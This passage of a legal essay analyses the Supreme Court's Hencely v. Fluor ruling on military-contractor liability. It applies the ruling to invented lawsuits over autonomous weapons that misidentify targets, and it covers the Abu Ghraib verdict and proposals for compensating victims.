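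The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, was a Taliban operative who worked on the base. A military program called Afghan First required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, to help the local economy and stabilize the government. The military screened Nayeb and learned of his past involvement with the Taliban but approved him anyway. Fluor provided logistics at Bagram, and one of its subcontractors then hired him to work in a vehicle yard. Base rules required Fluor to escort workers like him everywhere except at their work site, and to keep them in constant view.

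Army investigators held Fluor primarily responsible. Its supervisors did not clearly understand who was in charge of Nayeb. They kept him on although he slept on the job and left his work area without a reason. He checked out tools that his job did not require and used them to build the bomb on the base. Fluor relied on a sign-out sheet, run by another Afghan employee, instead of escorting Nayeb to the exit at the end of his shift. As a result, he went undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack.

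Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law for negligent supervision, negligent retention of an employee and negligently letting Nayeb have the tools. The trial court ruled for Fluor, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed under Silberman's test, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) calls the "command-authority" test. Under that test, it did not matter that Fluor had allegedly disobeyed the military.

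### Why the majority let the suit go on

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for Hencely in an opinion by Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson. No statute or constitutional provision expressly barred the suit, and the combatant activities exception does not itself apply to contractors. The only other possible basis for barring the suit was *Boyle*, which Thomas thought contradicted the Fourth Circuit's rule.

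*Boyle* protects a contractor when the government directed what the plaintiff is suing over. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but by its own account it had also told Fluor to supervise Nayeb. Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law by watching him. Thomas borrowed Garland's comparison with the air conditioner and quoted his dissent several times.

Thomas also relied on the wording of the exception, which covers the combatant activities "of the military." Like the discretionary function exception, it protects the government's own decisions. The Fourth Circuit had concluded that Hencely's claims would not require a court to judge whether military decisions were reasonable, but it barred them because they arose from a war. Thomas took this to mean that the lower court had never looked for the conflict that *Boyle* requires.

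The opinion leaves a narrower defense possible. Quoting *Badilla*, Thomas wrote that a significant conflict requires that the plaintiff be challenging what can reasonably count as "the military's own conduct or decision" and that state law clash with it. Even if a contractor shows both, the defense is not certain, because Thomas only assumed for the sake of argument that the federal interest in battlefield decisions can displace state law.

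Much now depends on what counts as the challenged action. The maker of the weapon that hit the bus would say the families are challenging an attack that a commander launched, while the families would say they are challenging how the company built its software. *Hencely* supports the families' description. The military's decision to let Nayeb onto the base was one cause of the bombing, but Thomas looked at what the plaintiff accused the contractor of doing. Under that approach, a commander's decision to activate a weapon would not turn the maker's engineering into a military act.

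### The case for a broader rule

The federal government sided with Fluor and proposed barring any suit that arises both from combatant activities and from a contractor's actions within the scope of its contract. This would be narrower than immunity for everything that happens in a war zone, since a contractor pursuing a private purpose would get no protection. The best argument for the rule is that the FTCA keeps the government immune when soldiers are careless in combat, not only when they follow orders. If the military hires a company to do work that soldiers would otherwise do, ordinary carelessness in that work arguably deserves the same treatment. The rule could have protected weapons makers very broadly, because a company that builds a weapon badly is usually still trying to perform its contract. The majority found no support for the government's proposal in precedent.

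Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, relied on the Constitution. They did not defend the Fourth Circuit's test either, although Kavanaugh had joined Silberman's opinion as an appeals judge. The Constitution gives Congress and the president the power to wage war and forbids the states to do so unless they are invaded or in imminent danger. The Court has long inferred limits on the states from how the Constitution divides power. In 1819, for example, it stopped Maryland from taxing the national bank although no federal law expressly prohibited the tax. Alito considered *Boyle* irrelevant because it protected the government's interest in buying equipment, while this suit threatened its control of a war.

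Thomas answered with cases from 1804 and 1852, in which the Court had held a Navy captain and an Army colonel liable for seizing property during hostilities. Alito replied that those cases had applied federal common law, not state law. He argued only that federal law must govern tort claims from war, not that the Constitution bars them all. Thomas thought the distinction irrelevant because, if the Constitution kept tort claims out of war in general, it would have barred those suits too.

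Alito's practical objections are harder to dismiss. Fluor planned to blame the military, which was not a party to the suit and could not defend itself in court. A jury might then have to decide whether Afghan First was a sensible policy and whether officers should have cleared a former Taliban member. Lawyers could question commanders under oath and demand documents about base security. The government might have to invoke the state secrets privilege to keep those documents out of court. The threat of suits could also make contractors weigh a commander's instructions against what a jury might decide years later.

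He also thought the trial might have to follow foreign law. South Carolina courts ordinarily apply the law of the place of injury, which would mean Afghan law as of 2016. Afghanistan's civil code covered causation and shared liability in one sentence each, and where no statute applied, its courts were to turn to an Islamic legal tradition. Thomas replied that US courts have long applied foreign law and that both sides in this case had invoked South Carolina law. The second point may not hold in a suit by foreign civilians, whose lawyers might prefer the law of the country where the attack happened.

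To illustrate Alito's objection about shared fault, suppose that a soldier's damages are $10 million, and that the military was 70% at fault and the contractor 30%. Under joint and several liability, a plaintiff can collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer. The contractor would therefore owe $10 million, although its own share is $3 million, because the military is immune and can't be made to pay the other $7 million. If each wrongdoer owed only its own share, the contractor would pay $3 million and the soldier would not recover the other $7 million.

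The rule also gives the contractor a strong reason to blame the military in court. Proving that the military was 90% rather than 70% at fault would save the contractor nothing in compensatory damages, but proving that the military was solely responsible would save it all $10 million. The contractor's defense would therefore raise military judgments, even though Thomas cited the Fourth Circuit's finding that Hencely's claims did not require a court to evaluate them. Joint liability works the same way in peacetime whenever one of the wrongdoers is immune, but the kind of evidence the contractor would use is particular to war.

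### What is left for weapons makers

FBT Gibbons' *No Blanket Immunity on the Battlefield* reads *Hencely* as ending both Silberman's test and the Fourth Circuit's version of it. *Bentzlin* is also much weaker as a precedent on preemption, because a manufacturing defect is hard to describe as the military's own decision. As a trial court ruling, *Bentzlin* does not bind other courts anyway.

*Koohi* is harder to assess because neither opinion in *Hencely* mentions it. The two cases differ in ways that help arms makers. Fluor allegedly failed to supervise a worker properly, while the Aegis companies sold the Navy a product that it then used. Sailors chose to fire, so the shooting was clearly the military's own act. US forces also had not directed any force against Hencely, so the rule that nobody owes care to a target could not have helped Fluor.

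But the passengers' families had blamed the design of Aegis, and Reinhardt never asked who had chosen that design. He inferred from the combatant activities exception that no duty was owed, and *Hencely* confines that exception to the government's own decisions. The better reading is probably that *Koohi* still bars claims that attack the decision to fire, while a claim about design has to be judged under *Boyle*. Trial courts in the western states may nonetheless feel bound by *Koohi* until the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court says otherwise. An autonomous weapon adds a difficulty, since no sailor picks the target. A maker would have to argue that once a commander has activated the weapon, the military directs force against whatever it selects.

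Other barriers do not depend on preemption. Letts also dismissed *Bentzlin* because the government invoked the state secrets privilege over the Maverick's capabilities and the pilots' orders. Without that evidence, the families could not prove their case and the maker could not properly defend itself. *Hencely* does not change this, and the same problem could end many suits over targeting software. But a maker cannot count on such a dismissal, because only the government can invoke the privilege.

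The political question doctrine is less promising for makers. In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), a separate suit over Flight 655 against the government and 12 contractors, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California found that courts had no standards for judging how much care the Navy should take in combat. The Ninth Circuit rejected that approach in *Koohi*, partly because a suit for damages does not require a court to direct military operations. Letts still applied the doctrine a year later, reasoning that soldiers' suits intrude on the military more than civilians' suits do.

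The Supreme Court sent Hencely's case back to the Fourth Circuit. As of early December 2026, no ruling from that court and no decision applying *Hencely* to weapons or other equipment was widely known, though lower courts may have issued some. The law firm Bracewell (2026) suggests that Fluor may now argue that the government expressly or tacitly approved much of what Hencely complains about. The maker of an autonomous weapon could similarly claim tacit approval, arguing that commanders adopted the weapon's errors as their own by continuing to use it after they learned of them. *Hencely* offers little support for that argument, since Thomas treated the government's silence about a contractor's conduct as a reason to let state law apply.

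## The tests applied to four autonomous weapon suits

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, predicted that the makers of fully autonomous weapons would almost always escape liability in US courts. One reason was that courts protected contractors when the government had chosen the design. The other was that rulings such as *Koohi* and *Bentzlin* protected contractors from claims arising out of war. The first protection had exceptions for designs that the military merely "rubber stamped" and for standard designs it bought off the shelf. Human Rights Watch expected these exceptions to matter little, because the military would almost certainly help design anything so complex.

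*Hencely* has removed most of the second ground. Courts now have to examine the particular conduct behind a claim instead of applying a categorical rule. Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) calls this a "conduct-specific inquiry." The first ground survives, but its exceptions matter more than Human Rights Watch expected, because companies now develop some weapons with their own money and can change the software after officials have approved it. How much of the prediction still holds depends on the facts, as four invented cases show.

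### Case 1: An air-defense system shoots down an airliner

US forces fighting abroad switch an air-defense system to autonomous mode, and it shoots down an airliner over land. Government engineers had written detailed specifications for the system, including one that requires the software to treat as hostile any aircraft that flies toward the base and does not answer an identification signal within 20 seconds. The airliner did not answer in time, so the software treated it as hostile, as the specification required. The passengers' relatives sue the maker.

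The maker should win on these facts. The relatives would have to argue that 20 seconds was too short, or that silence should not count as hostility. Officials decided both points after weighing the danger to airliners against the danger to the base, and *Boyle* protects that kind of choice. The maker could also cite *Koohi*, though it would not need to.

The relatives would have a stronger case if they could find a flaw that no official chose. Suppose the system's logs show that the airliner did answer, but the software attached the answer to a different aircraft. If the specifications required correct matching, the product did not conform to them. If they did not mention matching, *Boyle* still offers the maker little protection, because the Supreme Court said in *Hencely* that there is generally no preemption when the specifications do not address the alleged defect.

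The maker would reply that the relatives are really attacking the commander's decision to use autonomous mode near a civilian air route. One way to test this is to ask whether the airliner would have survived if the commander had made the same decision but the weapon had lacked the alleged flaw. If so, the relatives can win without a jury finding that the commander was wrong. The court must still ask who chose the feature they want changed. Officials set the 20-second limit, so the test would bar the claim about it, even though a longer limit might also have saved the airliner. The test would let the claim about the mismatched answer proceed. No court has put the test in quite these terms, but it follows fairly directly from *Boyle* and *Hencely*.

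### Case 2: A drone's target recognizer attacks US troops

A company develops an attack drone with its own money, and the Army orders 500 of them by model number. One drone's recognizer mistakes a US patrol for an enemy unit and kills three soldiers. Their families sue the company.

The families start with an advantage, because *Hencely* also repeated that *Boyle* generally does not protect the seller of a stock model. They would argue that the Army never saw the training data and had no reason to want a recognizer that mistakes American soldiers for the enemy. The soldiers would have survived the same decision to launch if the recognizer had worked properly.

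The company would answer that officials tested the drone and fielded it anyway, and that a commander then launched it with a friendly patrol in the search area. As with the bus, this answer helps against a claim that the error rate was too high for any military use, but not much against the narrower claim that the company should have trained the recognizer on more pictures of US troops, so the narrower claim would probably go ahead.

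A modification requested by the Army could change the result. Suppose the drone originally attacked only when its recognizer gave a confidence score of at least 95%, and the Army had the company lower this threshold to 80% so that fewer enemy units would escape. If the patrol's score was 85%, the drone attacked only because of the Army's change, and *Boyle* probably bars a claim over the setting. If the score was 97%, the drone would have attacked at either setting, so the company cannot blame the change.

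The families could still lose even if their claims were not preempted. If the manual required operators to keep the drone at least two kilometers from friendly troops, and the commander launched it 500 meters from them, a jury might decide that the commander's mistake was the only legal cause of the deaths.

### Case 3: Company engineers install an unapproved update

The maker's engineers work beside US troops at a forward base. Their contract requires the government to approve every new version of the weapon's software. The weapon has been missing targets in dusty conditions, so the engineers install a retrained model without seeking approval. Two days later the weapon destroys an ambulance, and the victims' families sue for negligent service.

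In a court that followed *Saleh*, the maker would probably have won, because its engineers were integrated into a combat mission under military command. After *Hencely*, this is the plaintiffs' best case of the four. Fluor, the contractor in *Hencely*, had also allegedly ignored its instructions. The maker cannot rely on *Boyle*, because officials never approved the installed version, or on *Yearsley*, because the engineers exceeded their authority. Contractors also had notice of this risk. As the Supreme Court pointed out, the Department of Defense said in 2008 that contractors were accountable under existing law for their employees' negligence.

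The maker's best argument is that the military informally approved the update. Perhaps officers complained about the dust, watched the installation and then sent the weapon out. But they could have known about the update without deciding what it contained. Also, only an authorized contracting officer can generally change a federal contract, so a captain's informal approval may count for little. The maker would have a much stronger defense if an authorized official had ordered that version knowing that nobody had tested it.

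The families must also prove that the update caused the attack. If the weapon kept its sensor data, experts could run it through both versions of the software. If only the new version attacks the ambulance, the families have strong evidence. If both do, the update made no difference, and the families would have to challenge the approved design. The maker could then invoke *Boyle* again.

### Case 4: An ally uses the weapon

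An allied government uses the weapon in its own war, with no US forces taking part, and the weapon destroys a crowded market. The combatant activities exception cannot protect the maker, because it concerns the US military's activities and *Hencely* ties it to the US government's own decisions.

Whether *Boyle* helps the maker depends on how the ally bought the weapon. In a direct commercial sale, the ally negotiates with the company and the US government only licenses the export. Licensing a sale does not involve choosing the weapon's design, so the defense should fail. In a foreign military sale, the US government buys the weapon from the company and resells it. If the ally received the version that US officials had approved for their own forces, the maker could argue that the US government still chose the design. The victims would answer that a suit over an ally's war does not threaten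 any US military decision. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

The political question doctrine may be a better defense. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit over bulldozers that Israeli forces had used to demolish homes in the Palestinian territories. The US government had paid for the bulldozers, and the judges did not want to question that foreign policy decision. A suit over a weapon that the US government financed could fail for the same reason, while a suit over a purely commercial sale has a better chance.

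### The Abu Ghraib verdict

Foreign victims used to have another possible way to sue. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction over a foreigner's suit for a tort "committed in violation of the law of nations." Three Iraqis used it against CACI, which supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib prison. They claimed that the interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" detainees for questioning, not that CACI's staff had physically abused them. After a first trial ended without a verdict, a second jury in November 2024 awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in all.

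The Fourth Circuit upheld the award in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* on March 12, 2026, before *Hencely*, when it still barred state-law claims arising from combat. The judges held that the bar did not apply because a claim under the Alien Tort Statute rests on federal common law, not state law. A federal statute displaces federal common law only if it directly addresses the question, and the FTCA does not, since it deals with suits against the United States and excludes contractors.

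Plaintiffs who avoid preemption in this way must show that the defendant violated a well-defined rule of international law and that the conduct had a sufficient connection to the United States. They also need a cause of action, or legal right to sue. State tort law supplies one automatically, but the Alien Tort Statute only gives courts jurisdiction, so judges had been creating that right themselves.

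The Supreme Court ended that practice on June 23, 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The plaintiffs had accused Cisco of building surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and persecute them for their religion. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that courts may not create new rights to sue over violations of international norms. She left open only claims matching three offenses known in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

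On August 28 the Fourth Circuit withdrew its March opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss the Abu Ghraib case, so the $42 million award no longer stands. The plaintiffs had tried to save the award by comparing CACI to pirates. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), they argued that the company had acted cruelly and for profit, without a government's authority and outside any foreign sovereign's jurisdiction. Judge Quattlebaum replied in a concurring opinion that piracy means robbery at sea. On November 30 the plaintiffs' lawyers announced that their clients had asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict*, 2026).

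The three men also brought state tort claims at first, but dropped them after a 2016 appeal. *Hencely* has since removed the rule that would have blocked those claims, though it is probably too late to revive them.

The statute has always been poorly suited to weapons that make mistakes, because torture and most war crimes require intent, and a maker whose software confuses a market with a barracks usually has none. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 would not help the victims in Case 4 either. It covers torture and extrajudicial killing committed under the authority of a foreign nation, and *Cisco* held that it does not reach those who merely aid and abet. The victims would have to rely on state or foreign tort law.

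### What can still defeat a suit

A plaintiff who overcomes preemption still has to prove a defect, which Human Rights Watch thought would be very hard with software. Courts often infer a manufacturing defect from a product's failure, because a product such as a car's brakes does not normally fail unless it is defective. They cannot infer a defect so easily from a civilian's death, because the laws of war allow attacks that kill some civilians incidentally. Human Rights Watch also noted that courts had hesitated to apply the idea of a manufacturing defect to software, because "nothing tangible is manufactured."

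Some courts judge design defects by what an ordinary consumer would expect, but they have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test. Others weigh a product's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was available. For learned software, an expert could test a safer design by retraining the recognizer on better data and running both versions on the same images. Human Rights Watch's doubt that plaintiffs would find comparable weapons therefore now looks too pessimistic for such software. However, the expert would need the recognizer's model and data, and the government may treat both as secret. Courts have also become more open to design claims about software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app.

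State secrets could therefore end a suit even if the plaintiffs had a good case. The Abu Ghraib trial shows that a suit can sometimes be tried despite secrecy. Interrogators testified by telephone under pseudonyms, and CACI complained that jurors could not see their faces. The Fourth Circuit agreed in March that this had hurt the company, but found that it could still argue that the abuse had not happened, that it had not been involved or that it was not legally responsible. That ruling lost its force with the August order, but its reasoning is still useful. A weapons case would be harder to try this way. A pseudonym can conceal a witness's identity, but the families in Case 2 may need to show exactly what the recognizer gets wrong, which is the information an enemy would most want.

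Under the political question doctrine, a company that made a careless mistake under military control could also have better protection than one that took part in torture. The Fourth Circuit generally refuses to hear a case if the military directly controlled the contractor or if the court would have to question sensitive military judgments. In 2016 it made an exception for conduct that was clearly unlawful at the time, which allowed the Abu Ghraib case to continue. An honest targeting error is usually not a crime, so the exception would rarely help victims of such an error.

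Makers can also argue, as in *Koohi*, that they owed no duty of care to the people the weapon targeted. Even if federal law no longer supports that rule, a state court could adopt it in its own tort law. The rule could defeat the claims in Cases 1 and 3, where the weapon attacked people it had wrongly identified as enemies. It should not affect Case 2, because the Army did not mean to direct force against its own patrol.

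Foreign law could also weaken the claims of civilians injured abroad, because the country where the attack happened might not recognize strict liability for defective products or might limit damages. But a maker has to explain how foreign law would change the result. Fluor never did this for Afghan law, which was one reason the majority in *Hencely* set the issue aside. The Pentagon had also told contractors in 2008 to research the laws of the countries where they would work.

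Many victims would never get far enough in a lawsuit for a court to consider these arguments. Human Rights Watch stressed the cost of lawyers and technical experts, a particular obstacle for families living far from the company's headquarters.

### Who should pay

Contractors are likely to respond to *Hencely* by asking the government to carry more of the risk. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that they would reconsider their contract prices. They can also ask for indemnity under Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute that lets the military promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous risks. The standard indemnity clause excludes willful misconduct or bad faith by the company's principal officials.

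A contractor should get the government's promise to cover judgments before anything goes wrong. CACI tried to make the United States cover any judgment against it, but the two had already settled their disputes over the contract. The March opinion held that sovereign immunity barred CACI's claim regardless of the settlement, and the August order dismissed the claim as moot.

Congress could replace much of this case law with a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor ... Are Not Preempted* (2026), Congress could leave the matter to the courts, bring back broad protection even for contractors that break their contracts, protect only those that were following specific government commands, or rule out preemption based on the combatant activities exception altogether. The August 14 survey listed no pending bill,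 but later legislation could change the effect of *Hencely*.

The broadest protection would bar the suit in Case 3, where the maker ignored its instructions, and so would give makers less reason to follow instructions. A rule limited to specific commands would be easier to defend, but Congress would have to say whether approving a recognizer's test results counts as commanding its design.

Other proposals would pay victims without a suit against the maker. Under a no-fault system, victims would only have to prove that the weapon harmed them, much as people injured by vaccines can claim compensation without proving negligence. The families in Case 1 could recover even though officials had chosen the 20-second limit, and nobody would need to disclose how the software worked. Human Rights Watch doubted that many governments would agree to such a system. It also objected that compensation alone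 does not assign blame and does little to deter future harm.

A proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof partly meets this objection. In *War Torts* (2016), she argued that an autonomous weapon could do something that looks like a war crime without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so no one would be criminally liable. She proposed holding the state that uses the weapon responsible for serious violations of the laws of war. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she argued that states should also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks.

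If the state had to pay, it would have a financial reason to demand better testing, and it could pass some of the cost to a careless maker through its contracts. This rule would also cover the ally's attack in Case 4, if the ally accepted it. But states would have to agree to pay, and the United States has so far kept its payments to civilians voluntary.
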